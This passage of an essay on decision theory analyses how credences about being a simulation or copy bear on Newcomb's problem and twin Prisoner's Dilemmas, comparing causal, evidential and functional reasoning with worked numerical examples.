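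The credence in being simulated therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that the simulated choice makes a difference. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, analyses a predictor who runs three simulations and follows the majority. All four versions of the agent have the same evidence, so each has credence 3/4 in being simulated. A simulated choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree. If each version takes one box with probability *q*, the chance of that is 2*q*(1 − *q*), and one-boxing is better when

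3/4 × 2*q*(1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 > 1/4 × $1,000.

An agent who is sure that all its other versions will take one box should take both, even though it thinks it is probably a simulation, because the other two simulations already form a majority. The best policy in Neal's example is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns the real agent $1,000,000.08 on average, eight cents more than always taking one box. This policy is also stable, because an agent who expected its other versions to take one box slightly more often would prefer two boxes, and one who expected it slightly less often would prefer one. Always taking both boxes is stable too, as always defecting was for Dorothea, but it earns the real agent $1,000.

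### Predictors who are right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues' predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate or guess, and is right 75% of the time. Biasing the coin toward guessing models a weaker predictor. If the predictor simulates with probability *t*, its accuracy is 1/2 + *t*/2, because it is always right when it simulates and right half the time when it guesses. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is *t* ÷ (1 + *t*). When *t* is 0.001, that credence is 1/1,001 and the predictor's accuracy is 0.5005.

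This is the accuracy at which Lewis found that one-boxers and two-boxers start to disagree. A causal reasoner who uses Generalised Thirding and attributes all of the predictor's success beyond guesswork to exact simulation will therefore take one box in the same cases as a reasoner who treats the choice as evidence of the forecast. The required accuracy is slightly higher for a double halfer, at about 0.501.

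A predictor with exact simulations can also be right 75% of the time if its staff don't always follow them. Suppose the predictor always simulates the agent, and an assistant follows the result half the time and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. The agent then has credence 1/2 in being the simulation. If it is the simulation, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by only 1/2, which is worth $500,000.

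| | Predictor simulates only on tails | Predictor always simulates, careless assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder's credence in being the simulation | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Gain from one-boxing if simulated | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Advantage of one-boxing, per decision | $332,667 | $249,500 |
| Expected number of decisions | 1.5 | 2 |
| Advantage per decision × number of decisions | $499,000 | $499,000 |

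The final figure, $499,000, is the difference between the $750,000 that one-boxers average with a 75% accurate predictor and the $251,000 that two-boxers average. Neal makes the same connection for a predictor who simulates the agent once. The benefit of one choice is $499,500, and two versions of the agent choose, so together they gain $999,000.

In Neal's calculation, a causal reasoner has just as much reason to take one box if the simulation often chooses differently from the real agent, provided the two have the same evidence and the predictor acts on the simulation's choice. Neal supposes that the two make the same choice with probability *R* and that neither can tell which it is. For a causal reasoner, the advantage of one-boxing is $499,500 whatever *R* is, because each version's choice has the same effect whether or not the other agrees. For an evidential reasoner, the advantage is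 $999,000 × *R*, since its own choice is a sign of what the other version does. Neal doubts, though, that a simulation could be good enough to leave someone unsure which they were and yet predict their choice poorly.

### Why thirding agrees with the best plan

The agreement between a thirder's credences and the average winnings follows from a general result. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) studied problems in which a single decision maker may face the same choice more than once without being able to tell the occasions apart. In their setting, one agent's choices depend on another's only because the two are exact copies, with the same dispositions and the same evidence. They proved that any policy that is best in advance is compatible with causal decision theory combined with Generalised Thirding, which they called "consistency".

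A policy here assigns a probability to each act for each possible piece of evidence. It is best in advance if it has the highest expected payoff for an agent choosing a policy before anything happens. It is compatible with causal choice if an agent who expects to follow it everywhere else has no reason to depart from it now. The argument compares a small change in the policy with a change in one choice.

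1. The agent considers raising the probability of some act by a tiny amount, ε, every time it has a certain piece of evidence.
2. Each occasion on which it has that evidence contributes ε times the causal gain from the act on that occasion. The chance that the change alters two choices at once is of the order of ε², which is negligible.
3. The change in the expected payoff is therefore ε times the sum of these gains, each multiplied by the expected number of times the agent is in that location.
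4. Generalised Thirding divides the same expected numbers by their total to get credences. The change in the expected payoff is thus ε × the total × the gain that a causal reasoner calculates on the spot.
5. The total is positive, so the gain from changing the policy and the gain from changing one choice have the same sign. If the policy is already best, no small change improves it, and a causal reasoner finds no act better than the ones it prescribes.

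When the software agent's chance of a match is 0.0015, a plan to take one box on either prompt is worth $1,000,000. With a plan to take both boxes on A and one on B, the real box is full with probability 0.9985, so that plan is worth $1,000 + $998,500 = $999,500, or $500 less. A thirder who reads A takes one box, but a double halfer who chooses causally takes both and does worse on average.

Double halfers can reach the better plan by changing their decision theory instead of their credences. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* pairs double halving with evidential decision theory. An evidential double halfer who reads A has credence 0.0015 that the simulation is also reading A, and treats its own choice as evidence of what that simulation chooses. Two-boxing gains $1,000 but carries an expected loss of $1,500 (0.0015 × $1,000,000), so the double halfer takes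 one box.

Piccione and Rubinstein's result guarantees that every policy that is best in advance passes the causal test, but some worse policies pass it too, because the test covers only small changes. For example, the policy of always two-boxing passes the test against Neal's majority of three, although it gives up almost the whole million. The guarantee also depends on the copies being exact and on the agent settling its policy before they act. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor who reads the agent's genes. An adult's resolution to take one box has no effect on those genes, so a causal reasoner would plan from the start to take two.

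Even without simulations, the ratio of the two payoffs can determine which theory does better. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) describes a predictor who forecasts choices from traits such as age, sex and education, and perhaps also from signs of the agent's decision theory, such as eye movements. A policy-maker can teach a whole population either causal or evidential decision theory. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if the policy-maker teaches causal rather than evidential decision theory. Suppose the agents have accurate beliefs about their population and the predictor is accurate enough for evidential reasoners to take one box. Causal reasoners then do better on average when Δ is below *x*/*z*, the ratio of the smaller payoff to the larger, which is 0.001 for Newcomb's sums.

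In the software example, *s* corresponds to Δ, since changing what the agent does on reading A changes the forecast with probability *s*. But Sjölander's comparison is about what to teach people before the predictor examines them. A causal reasoner who is already in front of the boxes and certain of not being a simulation could accept that comparison and still take both boxes.

### Suspicions and large prizes

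One objection to a threshold of one in a thousand is that it lets remote possibilities determine a causal reasoner's choice. Suppose an agent is told that the predictor uses a questionnaire but has 1% credence that it secretly runs an exact simulation. The calculation is the same as for a 1% chance of a match, so a thirder expects about $8,911 more from taking one box. With a prize of $1 billion, a credence of one in a million would almost be enough to favor one box. Someone could therefore influence causal reasoners by offering larger prizes, without building better simulations.

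Neal avoids the objection by considering only agents whose evidence about how the predictor works is strong enough that they can ignore the possibility of being wrong. He sets aside agents who merely suspect a simulation. He recommends taking one box when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, and both boxes when it relies on statistics about groups of people, such as how often philosophy graduate students take one box. This restriction is a reasonable way to define the puzzle, but it doesn't help a person who suspects a simulation. By Neal's own weighting of the payoffs, his advice to take both boxes from a statistical predictor holds only if the person's credence in being simulated is below 1/1,001.

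If Neal is right that only simulation can forecast human choices almost perfectly, the predictor's record should affect how seriously the agent takes the possibility of simulation. Suppose the agent starts with credence 1 in 10,000 that the predictor runs simulations that never err, and otherwise thinks it uses statistics and is right 90% of the time. If the predictor has been right about its last 100 subjects, which a statistical predictor would manage about once in 37,650 times, the odds that it simulates people rise to nearly four to one. If it had been right about only 90 of the 100, the agent could rule out perfect simulation.

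Only some simulations count towards the threshold. Neal mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that the whole situation is unreal, with no real agent and no money. A choice made in such a simulation benefits nobody, so this possibility favours neither option. Other simulations favour two-boxing. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5% that it is in a simulation run by the predictor as described and 0.45% that it is in one run by a predictor who fills the box only for two-boxers. The difference of 0.05% gives one-boxing an expected gain of $500. This is less than the roughly $990 the agent expects to lose by one-boxing in case it is real, so it should take both boxes. Such possibilities cancel only if the agent has no better reason to expect one kind of predictor than the other. In Newcomb's problem the agent does have a better reason, because it has been told which choice earns the million,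 but an agent that merely imagines unknown simulators has much less evidence about which choice they would reward.

Doubting that the simulation is conscious lowers an agent's credence that they are the simulation, but not to zero. An agent certain that the simulation had no experiences could conclude that they were real, but an agent merely unsure about functionalism, the view Neal relies on, cannot. A person with credence 1/10 in functionalism and credence 1/10 that the predictor simulates people still has credence of about 1/100 that a conscious simulation of them exists, which is ten times the credence a thirder needs.

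How much the simulated agent cares about the real one matters in the same way. If it values the real agent's money at a hundredth of its own, the million is worth only $10,000 to it, and its credence in being the simulation must be above 1/11. Neal replies that such indifference may be incoherent. He argues that who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so a person who cared only about the present "me" would have no reason to care about their own future either. A critic can answer that a future self continues one's own life, whereas the real agent has a separate life.

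The most direct reply accepts that a small chance can decide the choice. It isn't strange to pay $1,000 for a 1% chance of $1,000,000, and an agent who one-boxes because of a 1% suspicion of being in a simulation makes much the same trade. If the prize is $10,000, the same suspicion leaves two-boxing better by about $891. As with any other gamble, a remote possibility changes the choice only when the prize is large enough.

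This reply assumes that the agent can tell a credence of 1/500 from one of 1/5,000. It can if a known lottery assigns the prompts. If it has only a vague suspicion, it has no precise credence, and the answer may depend on disputed starting weights. The tenfold discount considered earlier for being a deceived copy raises the match probability above which the software agent should take one box from 0.001 to 0.01. If the true probability is 0.005, equal weights favour taking one box and discounted weights favour taking two.

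## Copies that decide alike without sharing evidence

A causal reasoner who knows that her only copy reads a different prompt takes both boxes, even if the two always choose alike. Cooper and colleagues formally develop one proposal for changing her choice, which drops the requirement of shared evidence so that she gives some credence to being anyone whose choices depend on hers.

### Twins in different shoes

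Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins whose shoes differ in colour. Suppose Ana's shoes are red and her twin's are blue, and both of them know this, so Ana can tell which twin she is by looking at her shoes. Suppose also that Ana is certain her twin will choose as she does. An *exact copy* of Ana would have both her dispositions and her evidence. Her twin is only a *decision-theoretic copy*, an agent that chooses as Ana does but has different evidence.

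The formal model contains an agent with a policy and "dependants", the people or things whose choices depend on that policy. A *dependence function* gives the policy a dependant would have for each policy the agent might have. If the two policies are always the same, the dependant is effectively a copy. Cooper and colleagues remark that their model does not distinguish exact copies from decision-theoretic ones, because it does not record what anyone observes. It therefore does not always determine what an ordinary causal reasoner would do, since she would use her observations to work out where she might be.

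They explain in an appendix why they left observations out. If Ana gives credence only to locations that fit her evidence, the people she might be no longer match the people whose choices depend on hers, and causal decision theory can then fail to recommend the policy that would be best to choose in advance. With the earlier payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator), Ana and her twin both defect, and each gets 2 instead of 3.

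They also wanted to leave open how the dependence comes about. A predictor might simulate Ana several times with different shoes while making a single prediction. Giving each run its own place in the model would assume that the predictor uses simulations.

### Putting the observations back

Cooper and colleagues also show that their results still hold when they add observations. A policy then gives a response to each possible observation, and they examine one response at a time while holding the others fixed. Any policy that is best in advance still passes the causal test if the dependence is smooth.

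Whether Ana should give credence to being her twin now depends on how one describes the twin's dependence on her.

- Suppose the twin does whatever Ana's policy prescribes for someone who sees blue shoes. Changing Ana's response to red shoes then has no effect on the twin, and Ana defects.
- Suppose instead that the twin does whatever Ana does on seeing red shoes, although her own are blue. Any change in Ana's response then carries over to the twin in full. The method can give Ana credence 1/2 in being each twin, and she cooperates.

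The blue-shoes description restores the ordinary case, in which a response to an observation takes effect only where someone makes that observation. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) studies settings with explicit observations. Updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that is best in advance, and SIA is another name for Generalised Thirding. The paper's result matches Piccione and Rubinstein's. Differences in evidence cause no problem in those settings because agents' responses are linked only when they make the same observation. Ana's case is harder because a response to red shoes is linked to a response to blue ones.

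### Choices that pass through someone else

Dorothea and Theodora, the bank robbers, resemble each other less closely than Ana and her twin. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each of her two occasions with probability

*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

The earlier model, in which Theodora usually follows the majority of three simulations, produces exactly this probability. At least two of the three cooperate with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, and Theodora cooperates with probability 5/6 when they do and 1/6 otherwise. As before, Dorothea assigns credence 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of the simulations.

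A simulated choice affects only the probability of Theodora's choice, since two other simulations also vote and Theodora sometimes goes against the majority. Cooper and colleagues model this with *transformation functions*, which assign to each act the agent might take a probability for each of the dependant's acts. If Dorothea expects her other versions to cooperate with probability 0.88, her cooperating as a simulation makes Theodora cooperate with probability 0.82, and her defecting makes it 0.68. A transformation function can also match acts that have different names. For example, if a copy faces the same boxes in the opposite order, the agent's "left" is the copy's "right".

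If Dorothea is a simulation, cooperating therefore raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that occasion by about 0.14. This benefits Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has a probability of about 0.81, so the expected gain is 3 × 0.14 × 0.81, or about 0.34. If Dorothea is herself, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. With the gain weighted by 6/7 and the loss by 1/7, both are about 0.29, so she has no reason to change her policy.

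| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected payoff | Does the policy pass the causal test? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | no |

Cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst policy available, but it passes because the gain and loss also balance there, so a small change makes almost no difference.

### Dependence without simulations

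In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random one time in five, so she cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. She expects the probability that Theodora cooperates on both occasions to be the same, which means Theodora cooperates on each with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1). No fixed number of simulated choices can produce this square root exactly, because combining independent choices gives a polynomial in *p*, but increasing the number of simulations can approximate it as closely as desired.

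*Generalised Generalised Thirding* avoids the need to imagine simulations. It gives each dependant a weight that measures how strongly the dependant's policy responds to small changes in the agent's. If the weight is 2, then as the agent's policy moves towards some act, the dependant's policy moves towards the transformed version of that act at twice the rate. Credence in being at a location is proportional to

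weight of the dependant there × expected number of times that location occurs.

When every dependant is a copy with weight 1, this is ordinary Generalised Thirding. The method works whenever the dependence functions are differentiable, meaning they have a definite slope everywhere. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in that case, a policy passes the causal test exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise the expected payoff.

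In the medication story, Dorothea's best policy is to always cooperate, which earns her 2.9. A causal reasoner who expects to follow this policy has no reason to depart from it, but more than one set of weights justifies it. The table compares the weights that Cooper and colleagues choose for this method with those from a simulation model that is accurate only for policies close to always cooperating.

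| | Local simulation model | Generalised Generalised Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of Dorothea | 1 | 0.8 |
| Weight of Theodora on each of two occasions | 1 | 2 |
| Credence in being Dorothea | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Credence in being in Theodora's position | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Gain from cooperating in Theodora's position | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Loss from cooperating as Dorothea | 1.6 | 2 |
| Advantage of cooperating | 4/15 | 1/6 |
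| Advantage × total weight | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last row shows the rate at which Dorothea's expected payoff rises with her probability of cooperating. Every permitted choice of weights gives the same rate, and therefore the same recommendation.

### The poisoned wine

This method and every other reasonable assignment of credences fail when the dependence is discontinuous. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it foresees any positive probability that the agent will drink it. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink.

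An agent who expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is safe. If it is in the predictor's position, its choice makes no difference, because nobody will drink the wine anyway. If it is holding the bottle, drinking gains 1. Drinking therefore has the higher expected value if the agent gives any credence above zero to holding the bottle. The agent could avoid this conclusion by giving no credence to actually holding the bottle, or by giving some credence to holding a poisoned bottle that its own policy ensures will never exist. Cooper and colleagues rule out both options and prove that no theory of self-locating belief can then always support the best policy.

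The trouble comes from the sudden jump. If the predictor instead ran one simulation and poisoned the wine only if the simulated agent drank, the best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202. A causal reasoner with credence 1/2 in being the simulation would be content with that policy. With 1,000 simulations, any one of which could trigger the poisoning, the best probability would be about 1 in 202,000. As the number of simulations grows, the best policy approaches never drinking, but it always leaves a small chance of being poisoned, which balances the temptation to drink.

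The method also assumes that copies randomise independently. Suppose an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither. If the agent and the simulation randomise independently, choosing each box half the time earns 50 cents on average. If they always make the same random choice, any box the agent takes will be empty, so its best policy is to take neither. But an agent who expects both itself and the simulation to refuse will think either box is worth $1.50 and want to buy one.

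### Could Ana be her twin?

Cooper and colleagues tentatively suggest why an agent might identify with something that is not a simulation. Perhaps whether something is a candidate for being you depends only on how it behaves or functions. If so, and you are certain that it will act exactly as you do, you should treat it as an exact copy.

The obvious objection is that Ana sees red shoes on her own feet and her twin does not. The updating rule therefore gives Ana zero credence that she is in her twin's position, whatever her twin does.

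*Against Self-Location* distinguishes two things a person might mean by saying she is certain she is not a simulation. She might be making a claim about which observer she is, or she might mean that her experiences are incompatible with being a simulation. An outsider could assess the second claim by finding out what simulations can experience. Ana's certainty that she is not her twin has the same impersonal basis, since anyone can know that the twin sees blue. Her certainty does not depend on INDIFFERENCE or any other rule for dividing credence among observers who match.

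A defender could answer that shoe colour is an inessential detail, like whether the boxes stand on wood or metal, and that two agents who run the same decision process are the same agent in every way that matters to a choice. This may be a good reason for Ana to take her twin's choice into account, but it doesn't justify doubting what colour her shoes are, because she can use the colour to work out where she is even if it is irrelevant to what she should do.

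The suggested justification also covers fewer cases than the method does. If a rival is certain to do the opposite of whatever Ana does, Generalised Generalised Thirding can give this rival the same weight as a perfect twin by using a transformation function that swaps the acts. Ana would then have credence 1/2 in being the rival, even though the rival never acts as she does.

### Beliefs or bookkeeping

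Cooper and colleagues want beliefs that would justify good policies, as well as a formula that picks those policies out. They require that the credences not depend on the payoffs, so that nobody can adjust Ana's beliefs to suit the stakes. When a predictor actually runs simulations, the method can reproduce the credences a thirder would already have.

The credences are harder to regard as beliefs when there are no real simulations. Cooper and colleagues note that if three simulations can explain a dependence, so can four, one of which Theodora ignores. With four on each occasion, Dorothea's credence in being herself is 1/9 instead of 1/7, and with 100 on each it is 1/201. Nothing she could observe would favour one figure over another, because Theodora runs no simulations. The advice stays the same, since every simulation that Theodora ignores raises the credence in being simulated and proportionally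 lowers the average influence of a simulated choice.

The twins' self-interest raises a further problem. In the medication story, Dorothea has credence 5/6 in being in Theodora's position. If she were really unsure who she was, she would have reason to care about Theodora's prison sentence, and Theodora always does at least as well by defecting. The method recommends cooperation only because it counts Dorothea's payoff at every location, including those where she supposedly is Theodora.

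Suppose a bookmaker offers Dorothea a bet that wins her $10 if she is in Theodora's position and loses her $5 if she is Dorothea. With a credence of 5/6 in being in Theodora's position, she should expect to gain $7.50. But the bookmaker makes this offer only to Dorothea, so she is certain to lose $5 if she accepts. The best policy in advance is to refuse, and Generalised Generalised Thirding also implies that she should refuse once the bet is part of the decision problem, because accepting never helps her. If the simulations were real, a bookmaker could approach all six simulated Dorotheas and pay $10 into the real one's account for each who accepted, and accepting would then be profitable.

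When the evidence excludes a location, the credences are therefore best understood as a device for calculation. An agent can use them to divide the slope of the expected payoff among the places where a change of policy would have effects, without believing that she might be her twin.

### Counting similar choices without doubting who one is

Evidential decision theory, which values an act by the outcomes an agent would expect on learning that she had performed it, needs no such device. Ana knows that she is wearing the red shoes and that if she cooperates, her twin will too. If the twin matches her choice with probability *r* whatever she does, cooperating is worth 3*r* and defecting is worth 2*r* + 5(1 − *r*), so she cooperates when *r* is above 5/6. The colour of the shoes matters to her only if it affects how reliably the two choose alike.

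Neal's version of Newcomb's problem illustrates this contrast. He requires that, given the participant's choice, the probability that the prediction is correct should not depend on anything else she knows while deliberating, such as that she lives in Paris or has a headache. An evidential reasoner with a headache therefore still takes one box. A causal reasoner with a headache who knows that the predictor's simulation feels none can conclude that she is real, and takes both boxes.

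Differences in evidence can cause trouble for evidential reasoners too. Cooper and colleagues cite a paper in which Conitzer constructs a Dutch book, a set of bets sure to lose overall, against Sleeping Beauties who follow evidential decision theory. The coloured paper in Technicolor Beauty shows how such losses can arise. In the earlier choice between going left for $5 after heads and going right for $2 per waking after tails, going left is the better plan. A double halfer who sees red paper has credence 1/3 in heads. If she also assumes that she would choose the same way on seeing blue, she goes right, and so does a thirder who reasons this way. She has counted the second waking twice, since it raised her credence in tails and also doubled the payoff she expects after tails. Without the paper, she would have had credence 1/2 in heads and gone left.

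Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory*, which treats a decision as the output of a procedure that other agents may be following. The agent chooses the output that would have the best results wherever that procedure runs. Ana would reason that cooperating changes both twins' choices and so raises her payoff from 2 to 3. Unlike an evidential reasoner, she would ignore correlations that do not pass through the decision procedure, such as the correlation between a harmless habit and an illness that share a cause.

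Functional decision theory still has to explain when agents with different evidence are following the same procedure. If "what to do on seeing red" and "what to do on seeing blue" are separate outputs, choosing one does not determine the other. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation in which the agent chooses a policy that specifies a response to every observation. Ana could then choose to cooperate whatever colour she sees. But she would do better, with a payoff of 5, if the red-shoed twin defected and the blue-shoed twin cooperated. Her twin would prefer the reverse, and if each acted on the policy that suited her best, both would defect. Functional reasoners keep the benefits of cooperation only if they treat shoe colour as irrelevant.

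The table compares the four ways of reasoning, assuming that they do, that the twins are certain to choose alike, and that only Ana's payoff counts at every location.

| How Ana reasons | Credence in being her twin | Her choice | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causally, with credence only where her evidence allows it | 0 | defect | 2 |
| Causally, with Generalised Generalised Thirding | 1/2 | cooperate | 3 |
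| Evidentially | 0 | cooperate | 3 |
| Functionally | 0 | cooperate | 3 |

Matching shoes would give the ordinary causal reasoner a reason to cooperate only if she cared about the same person's payoff, say Ana's, whichever twin she turned out to be. She could then have credence 1/2 in being the twin whose cooperation benefits Ana. If she cared only about her own sentence, cooperating would leave her worse off by 2 in either position, so she would defect even with no evidence about which twin she was.

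Neal does not regard the lost cooperation as a mistake. He thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma and the decision whether to vote in a large election resemble a version of Newcomb's problem with an impersonal prediction, and that causal decision theory is right to recommend defecting and staying home. He adds that the usual assumptions about these cases rule out most people's actual motives. A voter may know that thousands of people think much like her, but she can tell herself apart from all of them, so on causal grounds she need consider only her own vote. An evidential reasoner in her place may treat her own decision as evidence of how those thousands will decide.
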